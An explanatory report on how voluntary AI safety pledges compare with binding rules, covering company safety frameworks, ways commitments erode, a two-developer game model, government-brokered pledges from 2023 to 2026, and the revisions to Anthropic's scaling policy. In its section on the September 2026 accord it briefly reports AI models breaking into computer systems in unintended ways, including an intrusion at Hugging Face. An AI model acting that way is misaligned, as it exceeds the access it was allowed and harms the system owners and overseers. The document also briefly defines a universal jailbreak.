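# Voluntary Safety Pledges and Binding Constraints in Frontier AI Governance

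## What makes a safety promise easy or hard to change

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Since 2023, these companies and others have made public promises about how they will test their models, guard them against theft and, in some cases, stop work on a model that turns out to be too dangerous. Many of these promises are in a safety framework, a published document in which a company says which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025. The frameworks mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, hacking, and models that act on their own.

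Safety promises are usually conditional, requiring certain protections if a model has a certain capability. For example, a company might promise not to sell a model that can help a novice make a pathogen until filters block such requests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, called this an "if-then commitment," and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) traces the general form to his work. The strictest version is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. A competitor clause weakens a promise by letting a company lower its safeguards if rivals do not have equivalent ones.

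A voluntary pledge is a safety promise that no court or regulator can directly compel the company to keep. A binding constraint is a rule that someone outside the company's management can enforce, by law, by contract or through control of the board. Some binding constraints are structural, meaning they depend on who owns the company or who appoints and oversees its directors, as when a nonprofit controls a for-profit business. A shared baseline is a minimum safety standard that applies to all competing developers. It can be binding, as in a statute, or voluntary, as in a list of promises that every rival signs.

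### Four questions about any promise

The line between a pledge and a constraint is less sharp than these definitions suggest. International agreements raise the same difficulty, and *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes them by three properties, each a matter of degree: obligation (whether the rules legally bind the parties), precision (whether the rules say unambiguously what to do) and delegation (whether outsiders have authority to interpret and apply them). These properties can vary independently. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly urged action in general terms. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, is vague but still hard law because courts have the authority to interpret it.

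How easily a safety promise can be changed depends first on who can change the text. A company can normally revise its own safety framework without anyone else's consent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, rates voluntary commitments poorly partly because developers design the commitments, define the risks, choose the tests and revise the result on their own. Amending a contract requires the other party's consent, and amending a statute requires a legislature. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) falls in between, since it lets a large developer rewrite its framework but requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

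How easily a safety promise can change also depends on who interprets it and who checks compliance. Frameworks often use phrases like "material increase in performance", and whoever decides what counts as material decides when the safeguard is due. The checker might be the company's own staff, an auditor it pays, or an inspector with legal powers to demand documents.

The last factor is what happens to a company that breaks its promise, since even a voluntary promise can have consequences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued in 2024 that companies could violate their frameworks without serious repercussions. A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries objected in the comments that a company that abandons a promise looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own employees. The reader added that the company may face claims of deceptive advertising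 if it used the promise to sell a product, and that a listed company may face claims that it misled shareholders. These consequences are real but hard to predict, and they depend on somebody noticing the breach. The safety pact that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is one of the weaker commitments. Duball reported it as "morally binding" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

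Abbott and colleagues left actual compliance out of their definition so that researchers could ask whether legal force improves compliance. The same separation is useful here because a company can keep a pledge for years with no penalty for breaking it, and a statute can go unenforced.

### Five ways a promise gives way

*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments as their models grew more powerful. A company can weaken a commitment in several ways, some of which do not breach it.

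A company can change a safety promise by rewriting it or by reinterpreting the existing wording. In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its framework that dropped its commitment to pause, so failing to pause would no longer violate the framework. That same month, OpenAI released a coding model without safeguards that outside readers thought its framework required. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

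A company can narrow a promise by exempting some cases while leaving the rule in place. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that in August 2025 xAI published a framework barring it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to such policies, answers that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act as agents. Some exemptions are part of the original promise. The companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) made some of their promises only for models more powerful than the best they already had.

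Postponement is easier to spot, as long as the promise had a date. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 organisations promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. By then xAI had a draft that was mostly placeholders, and its fuller version came six months late.

Finally, a company may not carry out its promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which companies scored highest on promises to mark AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and lowest on promises to secure model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model. Outsiders can look for a watermark but cannot inspect a company's security arrangements, so a low score on security may reflect a lack of disclosure as well as a lack of effort.

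Real cases do not always fall into one of the five. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further checks had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. Only Google had the information to determine whether this was true, which would make the published evaluation a week late, or whether it had read "material increase" very narrowly.

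### What commercial pressure consists of

Release schedules put the most immediate pressure on safety promises. In 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI pushed GPT-4o's internal testing through in one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Rivals' launches add to the pressure, since a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that falling behind leads developers to act less safely.

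The need to raise money also puts pressure on safety promises, but more slowly. Training a frontier model can cost billions of dollars, which developers raise from investors and suppliers of computing power. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that these backers will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns, so even a company founded to promote safety has to behave like a profit-maximiser to stay at the frontier. A stock market listing gives more people a claim on those returns. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and advertising a $30 trillion market, in the same weeks that its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

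A safeguard can weaken without any visible decision to abandon it. Jonas Schuett, whose work *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reviews, has noted that the high cost of a pause gives companies a strong incentive to comply superficially. If crossing a capability threshold means stopping work, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it come under pressure to say it hasn't.

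### Two developers and a costly safeguard

A small example shows why good intentions may not be enough. Two developers each decide whether to keep or drop a burdensome safeguard, such as a month of testing before every release. Each cell gives one developer's payoff, which covers everything that developer cares about. The same table applies to its rival. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

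| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps** | 8 | 1 |
| **Developer drops** | 10 | 4 |

If the rival keeps the safeguard, the developer gets 8 by keeping it too and 10 by dropping it, so it drops it. If the rival drops the safeguard, the developer gets 1 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it, so it still drops it. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop the safeguard and get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when neither company is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

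In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) similarly described the industry's position as a collective action problem and listed conditions that make cooperation more likely. All of these conditions except trust correspond to cells in the table: a large gain from joint restraint (the 8), a small loss for whoever holds back alone (the 1), little advantage in being the only one to defect (the 10) and a heavy shared loss if everyone defects (the 4).

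An expected penalty, F, for dropping the safeguard reduces the payoff from dropping it to 10 − F if the rival keeps its safeguard and 4 − F if the rival drops it. Keeping the safeguard still yields 8 in the first case and 1 in the second. Keeping is therefore better when F is above 2 if the rival keeps, and when F is above 3 if the rival drops. So a developer should keep the safeguard whatever its rival does if F is above 3, and drop it whatever its rival does if F is below 2.

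When F is between 2 and 3, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At F = 2.5, a company whose rival keeps the safeguard gets 8 by keeping it too and 7.5 by dropping it, but if the rival drops it, the company gets only 1 by keeping it and 1.5 by dropping it. Both companies would be glad to keep the safeguard, but each will do so only if it has some assurance that the other will too.

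The expected penalty, F, is the chance of getting caught times the sanction. With a sanction of 10, F is 1 if the chance is one in ten and 5 if it is one in two. Better checking can therefore raise F as much as a bigger fine. But a company that interprets its own promise can decide that what the checker found was no breach, and a company that can rewrite the promise beforehand faces no formal penalty.

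A dispute from September 2026 depends on the size of F. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that others could verify their commitments, and cited the supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the example, both can be right. If reputation and existing law already put F between 2 and 3, reliable information about rivals may be enough to keep both companies using the safeguard. If F is below 2, both will drop it even if the evaluators report accurately.

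Assurance can also come from a common measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, information that developers seldom reveal, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

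More elaborate models of the race give some of the same results as the small one. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the White House pact of September 2026 does not slow the race, because it carries no penalties and lets each developer choose how much of its computing power goes into research. But fear of disaster can partly replace a penalty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that risk an accident that would permanently end both firms' profits. When the firms are level, both pause unless their capabilities are too far above what safety work can handle, in which case both race.

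The size of the danger, or the developers' estimate of it, can determine whether there is a dilemma at all. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players who always choose the safe option have an expected payoff of 59 each. Two who always choose the unsafe option expect 68 each, before accounting for their risk of losing everything. Mutual caution gives a higher expected payoff only if that risk is above about 13%. Two developers who believed it was 5% would see no benefit in agreeing to be cautious.

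The main objection to the example is that it leaves out the customers and staff that safety can attract, which would change the payoffs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then become interested in the practice themselves. If keeping the safeguard always earned a developer a bonus of more than 3, the bonus would have the same effect as a penalty of that size, and both developers would keep the safeguard without any law. That is a demanding condition, though. Suppose a developer earns the bonus only by standing out, when its rival has dropped the safeguard. Then, if the rival keeps the safeguard, dropping it still yields 10 and keeping it yields 8, so the likely result is one careful company and one careless one. Amodei's evidence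 is one executive's experience of hiring, and he concedes in the same essay that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". The effect is probably strongest for practices that recruits and customers can see.

### Flexibility and law

The case for letting companies set their own rules rests on speed, expertise and the chance to learn. Developers know their systems better than anyone else, and they can revise a framework in weeks when a model does something unexpected. A legislature may need years, and the test it writes into law may no longer measure anything useful. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Karnofsky argued that voluntary commitments let companies prepare for catastrophic risks before people agree on how near those risks are, and that they could serve as prototypes for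 regulation. To some extent they have, since rules in the European Union, California and New York drew on company frameworks. An essay in City Journal says self-regulation is the most likely path to sensible measures, and *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed the White House pact as a step towards it, with questions still open. The history of treaties offers some encouragement, since the precise Montreal Protocol followed the vague ozone convention of 1985 by only two years.

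The case for law is that it can be enforced and that it burdens all developers equally. A statute binds developers that would never have signed a pledge, and it keeps careful developers from losing market share because of their care. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* made this argument in 2024, calling for enforceable standards that apply uniformly, because without them some firms will cut corners and leave society with the consequences. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's promise to pause failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. In the two-developer example, a law raises F for both companies and gives each a reason to expect the other to comply. The heads of three rival developers have accepted part of the argument. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and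 Amodei had each published a plan that included independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagreed about Washington's role. But a legally binding rule can still be weak. If a statute requires companies to follow frameworks they write themselves, an auditor may find perfect compliance with a framework that requires very little. Gallagher prefers a model from financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards, rather than the companies being audited.

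## Pledges arranged by governments, from the 2023 White House list to the 2026 accord

Companies write most safety pledges alone, but several times since 2023 a government has brought rival developers together to sign the same list of voluntary commitments. None of the four lists in the table carries a known penalty, and only one provides for an outsider to check a company's work.

| Pledge | Signatories | Deadline | Outside check | Penalty |
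|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | None | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 organisations, later 20 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | None | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | None in the text; a task force later set 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor that reports to the company's board | None announced |
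| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### Eight promises in 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

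- have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, a practice known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and with each other
- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish each model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses
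- give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The promises vary widely in how much they demand. The last is hard to break, since almost any medical or climate project counts towards it. The promise on model weights is more specific and includes limiting access to staff whose jobs require it. But the companies set no dates and named nobody to inspect the results. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could in principle act against a company that misled customers, but that would not compel anyone to red-team a model.

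The companies carried out part of the list quickly. Within a week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body where they could share safety information as they had promised. This promise took less effort to keep than most of the others, and outsiders could more easily see it being kept.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero in that category, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50%.

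The scores are hard to read as rates of compliance. A company that kept its promises may score low because it disclosed little, while a company that publishes a good policy and ignores it gets credit. Some signatories also had little to comply with. Several promises applied only to models beyond the existing frontier, and a company such as Palantir, which mainly sells data analysis software, was not trying to build one. The study does show that the signatories had not given the public enough information to judge whether they complied. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify. A full description of a company's security defences would help a thief, but the company could publish an outside assessor's verdict instead.

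### A deadline in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific than the White House list. The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Unlike the White House signatories, they included organizations from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates.

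Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would in the extreme case neither develop nor deploy the model. The 2023 list contained nothing comparable to this commitment to pause. Signatories also promised to be open about how they were carrying out these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

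When the companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, three already had one: Anthropic since September 2023, OpenAI since December 2023 and Google DeepMind since the week before the Seoul summit. Naver followed in June 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and xAI released a draft that month. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, ten of which were original Seoul signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai were not in the count.

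So the pledge could have led to at most seven of those ten frameworks, but the timing suggests it contributed substantially to those seven. Missing the deadline carried no formal penalty, yet six companies produced something in the month it fell. Anyone could see whether a company had a document by then, and a company without one would have stood out among its rivals. This pressure did little to improve quality, as xAI's placeholders showed. Each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had crossed them. The signatories also created no body to rule on disputes. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, nobody had the authority to decide whether the new policy was still consistent with what it had signed in Seoul.

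### The accord of September 2026

President Donald Trump posted the next pledge on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and list its signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball and Londono call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Duball lists the same six companies and describes the same four-point plan. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed both earlier lists, are not among the six. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and Trump made it the federal government's preferred term in a separate executive order the same day, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

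The accord is two pages long, and one of those is signatures. Five chief executives signed, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in ways nobody intended.
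2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The clause about models breaking into systems followed incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, including the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026.

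In technical standards, "should" conventionally marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. The signatories did commit to the measures whether or not a law follows, so "should" does not make the accord meaningless. But it makes a weak effort easier to defend, and the four layers already leave a lot to the company's judgment. They set no level of danger at which a company must stop, whereas the Seoul signatories had promised to set such levels for themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

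The accord's layers resemble the system for auditing listed companies' accounts, but they lack several of its safeguards. A listed American company also picks its own auditor, through a committee of its board, but the auditor has to follow common standards, a public oversight board can inspect and discipline it, and shareholders can read its opinion. Under the AI accord, each company has a committee and chooses its auditor, but there are no common auditing standards and no public board to oversee the auditors. No agency licenses them, and neither the company nor its auditor has to publish what the audit finds.

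Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) added that without rules, careful auditors risk losing work to careless ones. Both pieces come from people who audit technology companies, and Desai's firm sells this kind of assurance, so they have an interest in the answer. Their worry is still reasonable, because a developer that wants a quick, clean report can shop for an auditor that will provide one, and outsiders who never see the report cannot tell that the developer did so.

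Keeping the findings private also limits what the audits can do about the race between developers. In the two-developer example, assurance about a rival can sustain a safeguard, but a developer gets no assurance from an audit that goes only to the rival's board. Signatories could share results at their regular meetings, but none of the four layers requires them to.

The accord also has no enforcer. Trump, who coined the "morally binding" label, said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC, the agency best placed to treat a broken public promise as deception. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the day's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police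 yourselves".

In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December, the task force and the developers had agreed on deadlines, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Companies are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses one.

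The order is a little odd, since the evaluators are due a month before the controls they are supposed to evaluate. The deadlines also cover only setting up these arrangements, not completing an audit. If Seoul is a guide, the companies will probably meet whichever deadlines the public can check. A board committee is easy to announce, but having one is little evidence that the controls work.

The accord includes an outside audit of each company's controls and a role for its board. The 2023 pledges had neither, though their signatories did promise outside red-teaming of their models. A board committee that has received a bad audit report will find it harder to claim later that it did not know, which may matter to a director who fears a lawsuit. Londono gave the accord a qualified welcome at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calling it "in many ways a positive step". That is a fair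 assessment for someone who wants self-regulation to work. But outsiders would need common tests and published results to compare one company with another, and the signatories have yet to agree on either.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The December 2026 pledge counts only loosely as government-arranged. King Charles III invited AI developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland, and about two months of negotiation followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

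There are ten principles. As LaCasse reports them, developers will make models "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep humans in control of AI systems and protect the environment. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. It is unclear how far the principles bind the signatories. Even a court with full authority over the text would have trouble deciding whether a company had been prudent enough, and the reported principles include no test or date that would help. The Seoul signatories promised a document by a certain month, but it is hard to say what would count as a breach by a Dumfries House signatory.

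The principles may serve as a record of what the heads of these companies are willing to say in public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the occasion to argue against building AI as a fully autonomous entity to which people might cede control. A critic could quote his statement if the company later built such an entity.

### A stage towards law, or a substitute for it

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy analyst, has defended voluntary pledges as a step toward law. This is plausible because a pledge gets companies to set up the teams, tests and documents that a statute would need. Once they have paid for these, a statute costs them little and mostly burdens rivals that have not made the same investments. Legislators also get the prototypes that Karnofsky had in mind.

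In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves*, published in The Economist in May 2024, former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley wrote that their time on the board had convinced them that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They wanted governments to start building rules immediately. The Center for AI Safety called voluntary commitments insufficient at around the same time. If these critics are right, even pledges that fail to restrain companies may discourage legislation. Ministers can point to a signing ceremony as proof that they have acted, and companies can cite their promises as a reason not to regulate them.

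The 2023 commitments fit Wildeford's account at first. The companies said the promises would last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so everyone involved expected law to take over. At the signing, the Biden administration announced that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. The order, issued three months later, used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, to make developers of the most powerful models report their red-teaming results and how they protected model weights. This made two of the eight promises legal duties, at least as far as reporting to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had not passed legislation, which would have made the duties harder to remove.

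The Seoul commitments have a better record. They spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks, which California, New York and the European Union later drew on in their laws. But the commitments only partly explain those laws. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before any of the four pledges existed, so company practice could influence the details of the European rules but not the decision to have them. California's law is stronger evidence against the view that pledges displace legislation, because the state passed it after most of the companies it affects had signed in both Washington and Seoul.

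The 2026 accord is the best evidence that voluntary pledges displace binding rules. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance, at the launch, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. AI safety bills had been blocked in the Senate that same month. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advancing technology had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, answered that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

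But Trump opposed new AI safety rules before anyone signed the accord, and he might have opposed them as firmly without it. The signatories also accepted in the text that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was a start and not the last thing they would do. "Eventually" is much weaker than the 2023 wording, under which the pledge would last until regulation arrived.

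On this record, governments seem to use pledges to pursue policies they already wanted. Biden's officials used one to prepare for rules, while Trump's used one in place of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* comes close to this position. It defends soft law, meaning norms that no court enforces, as a temporary measure, and warns that treating it as permanent could produce a decade of commitments with no enforceable accountability. By December 2026, more than three years had passed since the 2023 list without a federal statute to replace it.

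The next opportunity comes in January 2027, when a Congress under Democratic control convenes between the accord's two deadlines. LaCasse reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates have all said what they want from AI regulation. Gates wants a standalone regulator. If the six companies have auditors under contract by then, legislators who want a law will have a working arrangement to copy, but opponents will be able to argue that the industry already has auditors.

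## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic made its own promise to pause in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published on 19 September 2023. Eight months later, the Seoul signatories made a similar promise to stop work on dangerous models in the extreme case. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise with regular reports, public goals and a few commitments that depend on what its rivals do.

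### How the first version worked

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale modelled on the one laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 covered systems that posed no serious risk, such as chess programs, and Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time. A model reached Level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to act on its own. Each level came with security measures against theft of the model and deployment measures against misuse by customers. Anthropic left Level 4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to define them once it better understood what such models could do.

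The policy depended on testing early enough to leave time to react. Anthropic was to test a model every time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Testing was supposed to identify the danger while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous capability. Because this margin was wider than the gap between tests, a model should not have been able to reach that capability without an earlier warning. If the next level's safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The promise covered training as well as release, so Anthropic could not comply by building a dangerous model and keeping it in-house.

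No outsider could enforce any of this. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic's own staff ran the tests and interpreted the results.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses from the first year, which few companies do. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. That is easier to accept for the delay than for the margin, because the testing schedule depended on the margin to be safe. Anthropic's remedy was partly to relax the rules it had broken. A new version of the policy lengthened the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin, because Anthropic no longer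 thought the science of testing could support a precise figure.

### The wording from 2023 to 2026

| Version | In force from | Pausing | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Restrictions may loosen in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Safeguards may drop if a rival nears a threshold without equivalent ones |
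| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Delay only in two situations, both defined by rivals' position | Rivals' position decides whether the commitment applies |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | As in 3.0, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0 |

In version 2.0, Anthropic said it was keeping its central promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it replaced many specific requirements with general ones. Anthropic no longer had to run tests chosen in advance, but had to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, the point at which it would need stronger safeguards. The new version also described the Level 3 safeguards by what they should achieve instead of listing the controls. Both changes have a good technical rationale, since a fixed test can miss a new danger, but they also made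 it harder for an outsider to say that Anthropic had failed to meet a requirement.

The same version broadened the competitor clause. In 2023, Anthropic had said it might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, even an ordinary commercial rival could trigger the clause if it had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would be adding little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

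Version 2.1, in March 2025, removed a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It also split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

Version 2.2 came into force on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with Level 3 safeguards. Until then, the Level 3 security standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic could therefore meet the standard even if a skilled engineer on its staff could copy the model. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued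 that the main Level 3 danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request) than from theft. The argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but Anthropic could have made it at any time in the previous 20 months and did so just before the standard first applied.

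Anthropic put the safeguards themselves in place on time. It was not sure that Opus 4 had crossed the Level 3 threshold, but applied them as a precaution. This is the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did, since the company could easily have justified waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. The safeguards include classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better safeguards. It says the policy also encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own frameworks, and that some companies have since built similar classifiers.

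### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic thinks every frontier developer would have to follow the recommendations to keep catastrophic risk low, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Most of the commitments Anthropic dropped are now among the recommendations. Version 2.2 required at least Level 4 security, meant to withstand theft by states, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. The nearest equivalent in version 3.0 is a recommendation that developers reach roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. For itself, Anthropic promised ambitious research projects on security, but did not promise to have better protection in place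 by the time a dangerous model exists.

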